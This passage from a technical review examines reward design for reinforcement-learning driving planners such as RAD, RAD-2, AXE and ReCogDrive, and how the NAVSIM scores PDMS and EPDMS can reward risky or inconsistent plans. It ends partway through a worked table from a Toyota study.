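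An earlier planner from the same group, VADv2, chose among 4,096 complete three-second plans. Gao and colleagues describe this set as too large for reinforcement learning to explore well. RAD's two lists combine into almost as many motions (3,721), but the network has only 122 probabilities to learn, and every run in which the car moves 5 metres forward helps it learn how good that distance is, whatever the steering was.

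The simulator takes the car's speed directly from the chosen distance. The published equations don't limit how fast the speed may change, so a simulated car could apparently go from 50 km/h to a standstill within half a second. Some collisions that RAD avoids in simulation may therefore be unavoidable on a road.

### Four penalties, each for one choice

| Event | When it counts | Choice it counts against |
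|---|---|---|
| Collision with a moving object | The car's outline overlaps the object's labelled box | Speed |
| Collision with a static object | The car's outline overlaps the object's blobs | Steering |
| Leaving the human driver's path | The car is more than 2 metres from the nearest point on it | Steering |
| Wrong heading | The car points more than 40 degrees away from the human driver's heading | Steering |

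The paper does not give the sizes of the penalties, an omission that Knox and colleagues' last check would have caught. The reward is also unusual because it contains only penalties. A car that stops on the human driver's path scores zero, the same as a car that completes the drive, unless recorded traffic runs into it. Zhang and colleagues' planner mostly stood still under a reward of this kind. RAD counters the problem by alternating reinforcement learning with imitation learning on real recordings, so the planner learns to make progress largely from the human examples.

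The two choices have separate rewards:

$$r^{\text{steer}} = r^{\text{static}} + r^{\text{position}} + r^{\text{heading}}, \qquad r^{\text{speed}} = r^{\text{moving}}$$

The network also makes two value estimates, one of future steering penalties and one of future speed penalties. For speed, the advantage comes from these formulas:

$$\delta_t = r^{\text{speed}}_t + \gamma\,V^{\text{speed}}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\text{speed}}(s_t), \qquad \hat A^{\text{speed}}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

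The advantage is the sum of the one-step differences δ from the current step onwards, with less weight on later ones. RAD sets γ to 0.9 and λ to 0.95, so each difference gets 0.855 times the weight of the one before it. The formulas for steering are the same, but with its own reward and value.

### A rear-end collision, step by step

Suppose RAD's car is travelling at 12 metres a second, 18 metres behind a van moving at 2 metres a second. Every half second it chooses its next move, and each time it chooses to go 6 metres straight ahead. The gap shrinks by 5 metres each time, and the car hits the van during the fourth move. Slowing to the van's speed at 5 metres per second squared would use up 10 metres of the gap, so the second choice is the last at which ordinary hard braking would avoid the van.

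In this example, the penalty is −1. The value estimates below are invented, but they drop after the last chance to brake, as a well-trained network's should.

| Choice | Gap before it | Speed value before it | δ for speed | Speed advantage | Steering advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 m | −0.1 | −0.08 | −0.59 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 m | −0.2 | −0.43 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 m | −0.7 | −0.11 | −0.20 | 0 |
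| 4 | 3 m | −0.9 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

The fourth choice receives the whole penalty, but its advantage is only −0.10 because the network had already predicted the crash. The first two choices, made when braking would have helped, get most of the negative advantage. No steering penalties occurred, so the steering advantage stays at zero if the network predicted none. With a single shared reward, the second steering choice would also have had an advantage of −0.60, even though the car was in the middle of its lane.

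PPO then updates the two sets of probabilities separately, with a band of 10% either way for steering and 20% for speed.

The separation is incomplete in two ways. Both choices depend on the same decoder, so an update meant for speed also changes the signals used to choose steering. A crash also ends the run, which prevents any later steering penalties. If the network had predicted steering penalties worth −0.2, and training counts the value after the end of a run as zero, as is usual, the last steering choice before the crash would get a δ of +0.2. The crash would then slightly reinforce the steering that came before it.

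### Adding a direction to the penalty

A negative advantage makes "6 metres" less likely, but it raises the probability of both the 24 shorter distances and the 36 longer ones, so it doesn't indicate whether the planner should go slower or faster. Over many runs the planner would learn that the longer distances are worse, but collisions are too infrequent for it to learn this quickly.

Gao and colleagues therefore add auxiliary objectives, which shift probability towards one side of the chosen option. For a collision with a moving object, training tries to increase

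$$|\hat A^{\text{moving}}| \cdot f \cdot (P_{\text{slower}} - P_{\text{faster}})$$

Here *P* with the label "slower" is the total probability of all distances shorter than the one chosen, and *f* is 1 if the object was ahead and −1 if it was behind. After the crash with the van, all 24 shorter distances gain at the expense of the 36 longer ones. Three similar objectives shift the steering away from a static obstacle, back towards the human driver's path and back towards the human driver's heading. (The published formula uses the advantage itself, which is negative after a crash and would push towards higher speed if training maximized it as printed. The version above follows the aim that Gao and colleagues describe.)

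Adding the auxiliary objectives to PPO reduced the number of test scenes in which the car collided from 84 to 30, out of 337. With the auxiliary objectives alone, it collided in 63.

### Collisions in the 337 test scenes

Gao and colleagues report that RAD's collision rate is three times lower than that of planners trained by imitation, based on a comparison with VADv2, the best of three such planners. RAD's network already had a lower collision rate than VADv2 when trained by imitation alone, so reinforcement learning reduced the rate by a factor of about 2.6.

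| Planner | Reinforcement steps per imitation step | Scenes with a collision | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADv2 | imitation only | 91 | 0.27 m |
| RAD's network | imitation only | 77 | 0.24 m |
| RAD's network | 2 | 46 | 0.27 m |
| RAD's network | 4 | 30 | 0.26 m |
| RAD's network | 8 | 42 | 0.32 m |
| RAD's network | reinforcement only | 48 | 0.35 m |

The drop from 77 to 30 collisions is far too large to be chance. The best ratio is less certain, because the difference between 30 and 42 collisions could be luck and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. Part of the gain may also come from practice with rendered images, since RAD had trained in scenes made the same way as the test scenes, while the imitation planners had learned from real photographs.

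Removing the penalty for hitting moving objects raised the number of scenes with a collision from 30 to 80, about as many as with pure imitation. Removing any one of the three steering penalties raised it to between 49 and 56. Without the penalty for hitting static objects, collisions with static objects rose only from 3 to 6, while those with moving objects rose from 27 to 43, even though this penalty applies only to steering. The shared decoder could explain the increase in collisions with moving objects, but so could ordinary variation between runs.

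None of the nine measures in the test records how far the car travels. The test measures the car's distance from the nearest point on the human path, so a car that stops early can still score well. A planner that avoided collisions by crawling would get excellent scores, and readers cannot tell from the published figures whether RAD became slower.

RAD had a smaller lead over VADv2 in a later test. *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared RAD and its successor with other planners on 256 different rebuilt scenes. VADv2 collided in 108 of them, 1.5 times as many as RAD, which collided in 72. Both tests used scenes selected for danger, so neither gives a crash rate for ordinary driving.

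### A swerve that can never pay

The penalty for leaving the human driver's path can punish a safe manoeuvre. Suppose a child runs into the road and the human driver in the recording brakes in a straight line. RAD's car arrives a little faster, can't stop in time and moves into the empty lane beside it. Once the car is 2 metres from the human driver's path, the run ends with a penalty, before the car would have passed the child safely. Ordinary lanes are about 3.5 metres wide, so almost any full lane change that the human driver didn't make also ends the run with a penalty.

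Making the penalty smaller would not solve this. The child is a moving object, so RAD penalises only the speed choice for hitting the child. The steering choice gets no penalty for going straight into the child, but it does get one for swerving. No choice of penalty sizes can make RAD's reward favour the swerve, so the planner could learn to swerve only from a human example.

The split can penalise the wrong output. If a fallen tree blocks the road, the car should stop, but the penalty for hitting it counts against the steering. If the car drifts half a metre sideways into a moving cyclist, it learns to change its speed instead of its steering. These cases are less common, and braking is usually the right response to moving traffic, which is presumably why the split works as well as it does.

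The surrounding traffic also distorts training because it only replays recorded motion. If RAD's car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may hit it. The auxiliary objective then shifts probability towards higher speeds because the collision came from behind. The planner can therefore learn that driving more cautiously than the recorded driver is dangerous.

### Which weights the reward can change

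RAD trains its network in three stages:

| Stage | What it learns from | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Labelled maps and road users | Layers that build a view from above, and those that find lanes, signals and road users in it |
| Planning | Human driving | A separate image encoder and the planning layers |
| Reinforcement | Penalties, alternating with human driving | The same image encoder and planning layers |

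The separate image encoder keeps learning, so the reward updates some of the weights that process images, but not those that detect pedestrians. If the detection layers miss a pedestrian, the planner still receives a second encoding of the same images, and a collision can train it to use that encoding. The planner may also learn from rendering faults in the images.

*AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets reinforcement learning change much less of the planner. A laboratory at the Korean university KAIST entered AXE in a driving challenge in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that also uses Gaussian splatting. The planner picks one of 8,192 stored four-second plans. After imitation learning, the researchers froze all 48.3 million of its weights and gave its decoder small adapters that adjust the frozen layers' output. The adapters have 0.54 million weights, about 1% of the original number. PPO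 trained only the adapters and a separate value network with 1.78 million weights.

AXE's reward resembles CaRL's. It multiplies progress by how well the car keeps its lateral position, then subtracts a penalty if the car strays between 1 and 4 metres to the side. If the car collides or leaves the road, it loses 1 point and the run ends. AXE applies this reward to the whole plan, without separating steering from speed.

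Rendering camera images is slow, which partly explains the restraint. Training covered about 940,000 decisions at two per second, or five and a half days of driving. It took 34.5 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, which is about four times real time. CaRL, which needs no camera images, ran at about 50 times real time on eight older processors.

Lim and colleagues warn that their car may run red lights, because the labels that train the planner don't include the state of the signal. The reward omits it too. Adding a penalty for running red lights might not be enough, since training with it could change only the adapters. The adapters use features from layers trained to detect drivable road and seven kinds of object, which don't include traffic lights. The features may still carry the colour of a light, but the training doesn't ensure this. RAD's perception layers do learn to detect traffic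 signals, but its reward has no penalty for ignoring them, so RAD also has to learn to obey them from human driving.

The AXE report gives no driving score from before and after reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the adapters improved the car's driving, or by how much.

### RAD-2: rewarding the choice among plans

RAD-2 returns to producing complete plans and divides the work between two networks, a generator and a scorer. The generator, trained on about 50,000 hours of human driving, produces 32 candidate plans, each refined from random noise. The scorer, trained with reinforcement learning, rates each candidate from 0 to 1, and the car follows a plan that scores well.

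Gao and colleagues don't reward the generator directly because a plan is a long list of coordinates, and training would have to adjust all of them based on one number for a whole drive. The scorer outputs a single number per plan, like the reward. If an update is wrong, the car picks a worse candidate, but every candidate still comes from a generator trained to drive like people.

Replanning is a second source of noise. If the car switches plans at every step, no single plan is responsible for the outcome. During training, RAD-2's car therefore follows each chosen plan for eight steps before choosing again. The evidence for choosing eight is weak, because the share of scenes with a collision stayed between 32% and 36% in tests with two, four, eight and 16 steps.

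The reward has a safety part and a progress part. The safety part is a deduction based on the moment in the drive when the car was closest in time to a collision, and the closer it was, the larger the deduction. The progress part is highest when the car covers 105% to 110% of a reference distance taken from the human drive, and falls outside that range. Standing still now lowers the reward, and there is no penalty for leaving the human driver's path. In one published example, RAD-2 changes lanes to pass a merging vehicle, while the imitation planner slows down behind it.

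The generator still learns from these drives, but by imitating corrected plans. If a plan led towards a collision, a formula shortens the distance it covers along the same path. If the car fell behind without any danger, the formula lengthens that distance. The corrections change only the speed, so the generator never gets an example of a better path.

To avoid rendering images, the researchers take the top-down view that the perception layers computed for each recorded moment, and shift and rotate it to match the simulated car's position. This is fast, but no image passes through the network, so the reward can't improve the layers that process images. The shifted view also can't show anything that was hidden from the recording car, and the other road users still move as they did in the recording.

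The results come from 512 dangerous scenes for collisions and 512 others for progress:

| What training changed after imitation | Scenes with a collision | Scenes in which the car covered the full reference distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 52% |
| Scorer | 34% | 73% |
| Generator, with speed corrections | 29% | 39% |
| Generator, with speed corrections and more imitation | 40% | 53% |
| Scorer and generator | 23% | 74% |

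Speed corrections alone prevented more collisions than the scorer alone, but they reduced progress, the side effect that RAD's tests could not have detected. The scorer alone reduced collisions and increased progress. These results support training a scorer, but they do not directly support the claim that it makes training steadier, because Gao and colleagues did not train the generator itself with the same reward. In the 256 rebuilt scenes where RAD collided 72 times, RAD-2 collided 64 times, a much smaller improvement than the one over imitation.

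The scorer can only choose among the plans the generator produces. If all 32 plans keep to the lane where the child is standing, the best choice is the one that brakes hardest. Increasing the number of plans from 32 to 128 without retraining mainly improved progress. The share of scenes in which the car covered the full distance rose from 74% to 81%, while the collision rate stayed at 23%.

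## NAVSIM's driving score as a reward for whole plans

RAD-2's scorer learned from complete drives, so its developers needed a simulator that moves the car and updates the planner's inputs. Rewarding each plan as soon as the planner produces it takes less computation. Yang and colleagues list benchmark scores as a common reward of this kind, especially the predictive driver model score (PDMS). *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) introduced PDMS to compare camera-based planners on recorded drives without generating new images.

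### How NAVSIM scores a plan

The planner receives sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive, along with the car's speed and acceleration and an instruction to go left, straight or right. It returns a plan for the next four seconds. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of the car along the plan, ten times a second, while all other road users move as they did in the recording. The planner gets no second turn. The score is

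$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

| Term | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| *NC*, no at-fault collision | Whether the car causes a collision | 0 for hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 for a static object, otherwise 1 |
| *DAC*, drivable-area compliance | Whether the car stays on the road surface | 0 or 1 |
| *EP*, ego progress | Distance along the route, as a share of a reference distance | 0 to 1 |
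| *TTC*, time to collision | Whether the car, at any moment of the plan, would soon hit someone if it held its speed and heading | 0 or 1 |
| *C*, comfort | Whether acceleration and jerk stay within limits | 0 or 1 |

The first two terms multiply a weighted average of the other three, so a plan that hits a pedestrian or leaves the road scores zero. Dauner and colleagues took the weights from an earlier nuPlan competition and found that equal weights would have produced the same top three in the first NAVSIM competition.

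The reference distance comes from PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from the nuPlan comparisons, which searches for a safe plan using exact scene data. Human drivers earn only 87.5% of the maximum for progress and score 94.8 out of 100 overall. A planner can therefore raise its reward by driving farther in four seconds than the human did. PDM-Closed is not an ideal driver either, as *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists its score as 89.1.

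PDMS applies to one plan at a time, and the published scores are averages over about 12,000 test scenes. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting averaged terms into the formula. For one planner with average terms of 98.2, 97.8, 83.5, 95.2 and 99.8, in the order of the table, the formula gives 87.5, but the correct average is 89.6. The two probably differ because failures coincide. A plan that crashes usually fails the time-to-collision test too, but the second failure doesn't lower its score any further.

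Because the traffic only replays a recording, the reward misjudges some driving. Dauner and colleagues point out that a collision from behind doesn't count as the car's fault, so the score gives a planner little reason to consider what is behind the car. The score also has no term for traffic lights or stop signs. Recorded drivers can't make room, so a merge that depends on another driver yielding is scored as a collision.

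Dauner and colleagues ran 151 planners in closed loop in nuPlan to check whether PDMS predicts good driving. PDMS matched the closed-loop results better than a score based on distance from the human path did, and extending its horizon from four seconds to eight improved the match. This is good evidence for PDMS as a test but weaker evidence for it as a reward, because none of the learned planners in the comparison had trained on it. A score can stop tracking driving quality once planners learn to maximize it.

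### The crash risk that PDMS accepts

PDMS gets mixed results on Knox and colleagues' checks. A perfect plan scores 1 and a plan that crashes scores 0. A plan to stay put makes no progress but is comfortable and keeps its distance, so it scores 7/12, or 0.583. PDMS therefore ranks the three plans in the right order, as did only two of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could check for this.

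Maximizing the average score can favor plans with a high risk of crashing. Suppose that many scenes look alike to the planner, and that a bold plan scores 1 in most of them and crashes in the rest. The bold plan has a higher average score than staying put unless it crashes in more than 42% of the scenes. A smaller gain offsets less risk, but still a substantial amount. Raising progress from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the score of an otherwise perfect plan from 0.917 to 0.958, which is enough to offset a crash in up to 4.3% of plans, or about one crash for every minute and a half of planned driving.

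### GRPO and a group of four plans

Most planners that train on PDMS use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For one scene, the current policy produces a group of *G* different plans. NAVSIM scores each of them, and the advantage of plan *i* is its distance from the group's mean, in standard deviations:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of plan *i*, *r̄* is the mean score of the group and σ is the standard deviation of its scores. The update then works much as in PPO:

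$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\Big(\rho_i \hat A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here ρ is PPO's probability ratio for a whole plan, and ε, often 0.2, sets the width of PPO's clipping range. The last term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the planner as it was after imitation learning.

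Suppose a planner samples four plans at a junction. Three avoid collisions, stay on the road and are comfortable, while the fourth hits another car.

| Plan | Progress | Time to collision | PDMS | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: drives on at a moderate speed | 0.8 | 1 | 0.917 | +0.98 |
| 2: drives fast and passes another car too closely | 1 | 0 | 0.583 | +0.03 |
| 3: drives slowly | 0.5 | 1 | 0.792 | +0.62 |
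| 4: crashes | – | – | 0 | −1.63 |

Plan 2 is a near miss, but training makes the planner slightly more likely to produce it because the crash lowers the group's mean score to 0.573, just below plan 2's score. If the fourth plan had scored as well as the third instead of crashing, plan 2 would have had an advantage of −1.57. Training can therefore fail to discourage a near miss when another plan in the group crashes, and crashes are most likely in the scenes where near misses matter most.

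*DriveFine* (Dang, Ang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Plan 2's advantage would still be positive without it, at +0.01, because the problem comes from comparing the plan with the group's mean.

If the planner finds a safe plan 5% of the time, 34% of groups of eight plans contain at least one safe plan. In the other two thirds, every plan scores zero, so the planner learns nothing from them. Larger groups help up to a point. Dang and colleagues' planner scored 86.7 before GRPO, 88.4 with groups of two, 89.6 with groups of eight, and no higher with groups of ten.

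### One score for every step that produced the plan

A network builds a plan from many smaller outputs, so training has to turn the plan's single advantage into an advantage for each output. Dang and colleagues' planner writes a plan as a series of tokens, much as a language model writes text. Each token stands for a coordinate, in steps of 5 centimetres, or a heading, in steps of a tenth of a degree. GRPO gives every token the advantage of the whole plan. If a plan gets a negative advantage because it leaves the road in the fourth second, training also makes the tokens for the first three seconds less likely, even though they follow the lane.

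Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ReCogDrive*, face the same problem in another form. Their planner is a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a plan step by step. Every step shifts all the points of the plan at once. The planner draws each result at random from around a calculated mean, so the step has a probability that training can raise or lower. The reinforcement part of the loss is

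$$L = -\frac{1}{G\,T}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat A_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, \log \pi\big(x_{t-1}^{(i)} \mid x_t^{(i)}\big)$$

where *x*₀ is the finished plan and *x* with a higher index is an earlier, noisier version. The advantage has no index *t*, because all *T* steps share it. The discount factor γ has nothing to do with driving time here. At 0.6, it gives the last refinement a weight of 1, the one before it 0.6 and the fifth from the end 0.13, since the early steps consist mostly of noise. With equal weights the planner scored 88.5, and with a factor of 0.6 it scored 89.6.

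Neither method identifies which second of the plan was at fault. Dang and colleagues partly address this by adding a second set of layers that revises finished plans. A revision's advantage is the score after the change minus the score before it, so it measures only the effect of the change. These layers raised the planner's score from 89.6 to 90.8.

Comparing plans within a group also requires them to differ in useful ways. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *PlannerRFT* that diffusion planners struggle to produce varied plans that suit the scene, so the rewards contain little information. They add a second branch that guides the refinement towards more promising plans during training without changing the planner's normal operation. They also train in closed loop, using a simulator they built that is ten times as fast as nuPlan's.

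ReCogDrive combines a vision-language model of 8 billion weights, which interprets the front camera image, with the diffusion planner. Li, Xiong and colleagues first trained the vision-language model on 3.1 million questions and answers about driving, then froze it. Imitation learning and reinforcement learning changed only the planner, so the reward could not improve what the system recognizes in an image. These are the average scores before and after reinforcement learning:

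| ReCogDrive | No at-fault collision | On the road | Time to collision | Comfort | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.3 | 95.1 | 94.3 | 100 | 81.1 | 86.8 |
| With reinforcement learning | 98.2 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 99.8 | 83.5 | 89.6 |

Most of the gain in PDMS came from the share of plans that left the road, which fell by more than half. The collision score didn't improve. A rise in PDMS therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the planner hits fewer people, even when most of the rise comes from a safety term.

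Training also needed a loss that tied the planner to its imitation-trained version. When Li, Xiong and colleagues cut the weight of this loss to a tenth of the best value, training collapsed and the score dropped to 85.9, below where it had started.

### Training on PDMS can lower PDMS

*Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) compared different rewards for training the same starting model. The planner, AutoDrive-P3, is a vision-language model that outputs its plans as tokens. After imitation learning it scored 87.8, with a progress score of 81.7. It drove safely but tended to brake early and stop short of where a human would.

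One version was then trained on PDMS and another on a safety-gated reward, which is zero if the plan hits a road user or leaves the road. Otherwise, the safety-gated reward is the sum of the plan's collision score, its drivable-area score and up to 1 point for ending near the human driver's endpoint.

| Training after imitation | No at-fault collision | On the road | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
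|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS only | 94.8 | 95.1 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| Safety-gated reward only | 99.1 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 81.5 | 89.7 |
| Both at once | 98.0 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Safety first, then progress | 98.9 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| PDMS first, then safety-gated reward | 98.6 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 88.9 | 91.8 |

Training on PDMS made the planner drive farther and crash more, and its PDMS fell by two points. Because the reward itself fell, this isn't reward hacking in the usual sense. Ye and colleagues explain that progress is the easiest part of the score to improve from a cautious start, so the planner learned to drive aggressively first. When training later began to improve its safety, it did so by refining the aggressive driving.

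Dividing by the standard deviation may have contributed. Suppose four of eight plans in one scene score 0.91 and the other four, which make slightly less progress, score 0.90. Their advantages are +1 and −1. In another scene, seven plans score 0.9 and the eighth crashes and scores 0, so the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65. The crash lowers PDMS 90 times as much as the lost progress does, but the gap between the advantages is only 1.5 times as large. Small gains in progress are available in almost every scene, so they can outweigh the crashes. This can't be the full explanation, though, because Li, Xiong and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation, and ReCogDrive's score rose.

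The planner with the safety-gated reward remained overcautious, and the endpoint term helps explain why. The term gives full points to any plan that ends within 20 units, presumably metres, of the human's endpoint, and subtracts 0.2 points for every 10 units beyond that. A plan that stops 15 metres short loses nothing. Most safe plans therefore get the same reward, so the planner has no incentive to drive further. The gate also lets through some plans that collide, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. A plan that hits a static object gets a collision score of 0.5, which passes the gate, and can still earn up to 2.5 of 3 points.

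The remedy is to use the two rewards in turn. The planner trains on PDMS for three passes through the data, until progress levels off, then on the safety-gated reward for two. In the second stage, the penalty for drifting is measured from the first-stage policy instead of the more cautious original, so that the planner keeps its progress while becoming safer. In one published scene on an open road, the imitation-trained planner got a progress score of 0.60, the first-stage planner drove off the road, and the final planner stayed on it with a progress score of 0.88. The procedure takes five passes, compared with ten for the planner's original schedule, which put safety first.

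The final score of 91.8 is the highest in the comparison, but the planner scores lower than it did with the original schedule on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. The drop from 98.9 to 98.6 on collisions corresponds to about 36 more collisions in 12,000 scenes, if all of them are with road users. All the gain in PDMS comes from progress, which at 88.9 is now higher than the human drivers' 87.5.

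PDMS also influenced the choice of the second reward. When Ye and colleagues added a time-to-collision term to it, all three safety scores rose slightly, but progress fell by two points and PDMS fell from 91.8 to 91.2. They left the term out because they considered the result overcautious. It was overcautious by the benchmark's weights, but under those weights a little more progress is also enough to offset a crash every minute and a half.

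The same two stages raised ReCogDrive's score from 90.6 to 91.0, with safety improving and progress falling slightly. The starting score is higher than in the original paper, probably because it comes from a later version of the model. The 0.4-point gain is too small to rely on, since three training runs of one planner differed by up to 1.1 points in Dauner and colleagues' tests.

### Smooth plans that contradict one another

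The second version of NAVSIM rates plans with an extended score, EPDMS:

$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TLC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

The new multipliers are driving in the right direction (*DDC*) and obeying traffic lights (*TLC*). The average now includes lane keeping (*LK*), and its comfort term (*HC*) now accounts for the car's recent motion. Extended comfort (*EC*) compares a plan with the one the planner made shortly before, and the plan fails this term if the two would move the car in clearly different ways. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) describes a filter that doesn't penalize a plan on a term where the human driver scored zero. According to *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (2026), other vehicles in the benchmark now respond to the car, and *Driving on Registers* adds that some scenes start with the car shifted or turned out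 of position.

The traffic-light term checks something PDMS leaves out, but it seldom affects the score. A simple network given only the car's own motion and the navigation instruction, with no camera images, scores 99.6 on it. Since a planner that cannot see the lights almost never fails this test, training on it can't do much to teach another planner to look at them.

Extended comfort does separate the planners. Ye and colleagues' tables give these scores:

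| Planner | PDMS | Extended comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 94.8 | 90.1 |
| DiffusionDrive (diffusion, imitation only) | 88.1 | 87.7 |
| AutoDrive-P3 (tokens) | 90.2 | 80.6 |
| AutoDrive-P3, PDMS first, then safety | 91.8 | 78.3 |
| ReCogDrive (diffusion) | 90.6 | 26.8 |
| ReCogDrive, PDMS first, then safety | 91.0 | 29.8 |

ReCogDrive scores 100 for comfort in PDMS and 26.8 for extended comfort. Each plan is smooth, but in nearly three quarters of the test cases it is inconsistent with the previous one. A car that replans several times a second could therefore start to accelerate, then brake, then accelerate again.

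ReCogDrive's score for extended comfort most likely fell from 86.5 to 26.8 during reinforcement learning. The 86.5 comes from a table of the extended measures published by Li, Xiong and colleagues, who don't label the row as the imitation-only version. But the row's scores for collisions (98.3) and for staying on the road (95.2) match that version almost exactly, while the version with reinforcement learning scored 97.8 for staying on the road.

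A change in the benchmark is an unlikely explanation. Dang and colleagues report that an error in an earlier version of NAVSIM made EPDMS too low, so overall scores from different papers are hard to compare. But DiffusionDrive and three other planners have the same extended comfort scores in the tables of Dang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues, even where their overall scores differ. The evidence would be stronger if someone had tested both versions of ReCogDrive side by side.

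PDMS scores each plan separately, so it neither rewards nor penalizes inconsistency between plans. If a car can cover the same distance by accelerating now or a second later, and both plans are safe and smooth, they get the same score. A planner can then switch between them every half second without lowering its score. Imitation learning limits such switching, because the human driver it copies did only one of the two.

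Training on PDMS doesn't always make a planner less consistent. Dang and colleagues' token-based planner still scored 83.8 for extended comfort after such training, and its EPDMS rose by 2.3 points. They report that EPDMS drops significantly when diffusion planners are trained the same way, and blame reward hacking and a weak link between the diffusion planner and the vision-language model. A difference between the two types of planner is plausible and fits AutoDrive-P3's scores. But the weak link can't be the only cause, because ReCogDrive had the same link when it was still consistent. Scores from before and after training are available for too few planners to settle the question.

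Using EPDMS as the reward instead would penalize the problem only lightly. Extended comfort makes up 2/16 of the average, so a fall from 86.5 to 26.8 lowers the score by at most 7.5 points, which a 24-point gain in progress would offset. Extended comfort is also awkward to use as a reward for a single plan because it depends on a second plan. Yang and colleagues add that fixed rules often miss whether a driver yielded at the right moment or changed lanes naturally, which is one reason some developers use human ratings. Neither PDMS nor extended comfort measures what happens when a car keeps replanning, which is when researchers at Toyota found more crashes despite a better score.

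## A Toyota study in which a better score came with more crashes

A score such as PDMS rates four seconds of planned motion, but a car that replans twice a second drives only the first half second of each plan. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) at Toyota North America and the University of North Texas trained a planner on a score of this kind. The planner's score rose, but it crashed more often when it drove in simulation. They found that each plan began slightly too fast, a fault that hardly affects the score.

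### One drive downtown and 90 short tests

Zhu and colleagues wanted to move a publicly released driving model to a new car in a new city with little data. The planner, SimWAM, is a diffusion model that plans from the image of one front camera. All the new data came from a single 51-minute human drive, which covered 13.2 km through a city centre and passed 50 stop signs and 10 junctions with traffic lights. They split the drive by street block so that they could train the planner on some streets and test it on others.

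In the open-loop test, the planner made a plan at each of 1,736 recorded moments, and a formula scored each plan from 0 to 1. The formula is NAVSIM's extended score with three more multipliers, for stopping at stop signs, giving way at pedestrian crossings and obeying a person directing traffic. The human driver scored 0.913.

The closed-loop test consisted of 90 four-second events. The planner made a new plan every 0.53 seconds, and the car followed each plan only until the next one. OmniDreams, a video generator from NVIDIA, produced the front-camera view from the car's current position. Other road users repeated their recorded movements. An event counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, left the road, broke a traffic rule or stalled without a reason.

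Zhu and colleagues checked whether the generated video could itself cause failures. When the simulated car followed the recorded human path, it completed all 90 events. When the planner received generated versions of real images, its plans ended a median of 15 centimetres from where they ended with the real images, and it made the same choice between going and stopping 99% of the time.

### Higher score, lower success

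Zhu and colleagues first trained the planner to imitate the human drive, then applied reinforcement learning with the score of the complete plan as the reward. In a separate test they skipped the imitation stage. The results with reinforcement learning are averages over three training runs:

| Training | Open-loop score | Success | Collisions | Rule violations | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
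| None (planner as released) | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Imitation, then plan score | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 0% |
| Plan score without imitation | not measured | 62.6% | 24.8% | 13.0% | 1.1% |

Training on the plan score after imitation produced the best open-loop score in the study but a lower success rate than the released planner had. Successes fell from 76 to about 70 out of 90 and collisions rose from 7 to 11, changes small enough that they could partly be luck. The last row is stronger evidence, because the same reward without imitation raised collisions from 4 to about 22.

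The released planner also failed events in the open-loop test that it completed in closed loop. Zhu and colleagues had chosen 45 of the 90 events because the planner failed them in open loop. In closed loop, it failed only 16 of all 90, so it must have completed at least 29 of those 45.

In Ye and colleagues' experiment, training on PDMS made the planner drive farther and crash more. Here the progress term fell slightly, from 0.908 to 0.896, so a reward for progress does not explain the extra crashes. Most of the gain in score came from the comfort term, which rose from 0.411 to 0.552. This is probably extended comfort, which compares consecutive plans, since the released planner already scored 0.81 on the other comfort term. If so, the planner's consecutive plans became more consistent while it crashed more.

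### A small excess of speed, repeated

To find the fault, Zhu and colleagues gave each planner the same recorded images and changed only the reported speed of the car. They then measured how much the speed in the first segment of the plan exceeded the reported speed. The excess was 0.18 metres per second for the released planner, 0.64 after imitation and 0.70 after training on the plan score.

They also tested whether the score penalizes such an excess. In 300 recorded human plans, they made the first segment 1 metre per second faster and left the path and all later speeds unchanged. The score changed by less than 0.001 on average. This is unsurprising, because the faster first segment moves the rest of the plan forward by only about half a metre, which is seldom enough to cause a collision.

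The excess adds up as the car replans. Suppose the car is 8 metres behind another and both are travelling at 5 metres a second. Each plan starts 0.7 metres a second faster than the car's current speed, holds that speed for 0.53 seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared until the car is back at 5 metres a second.

| Plan | Gap when the plan starts | Speed in the part that the car drives | Smallest gap if the car completed the plan |
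|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 m | 5.7 m/s | 7.6 m |
| 2 | 7.6 m | 6.4 m/s | 6.6 m |
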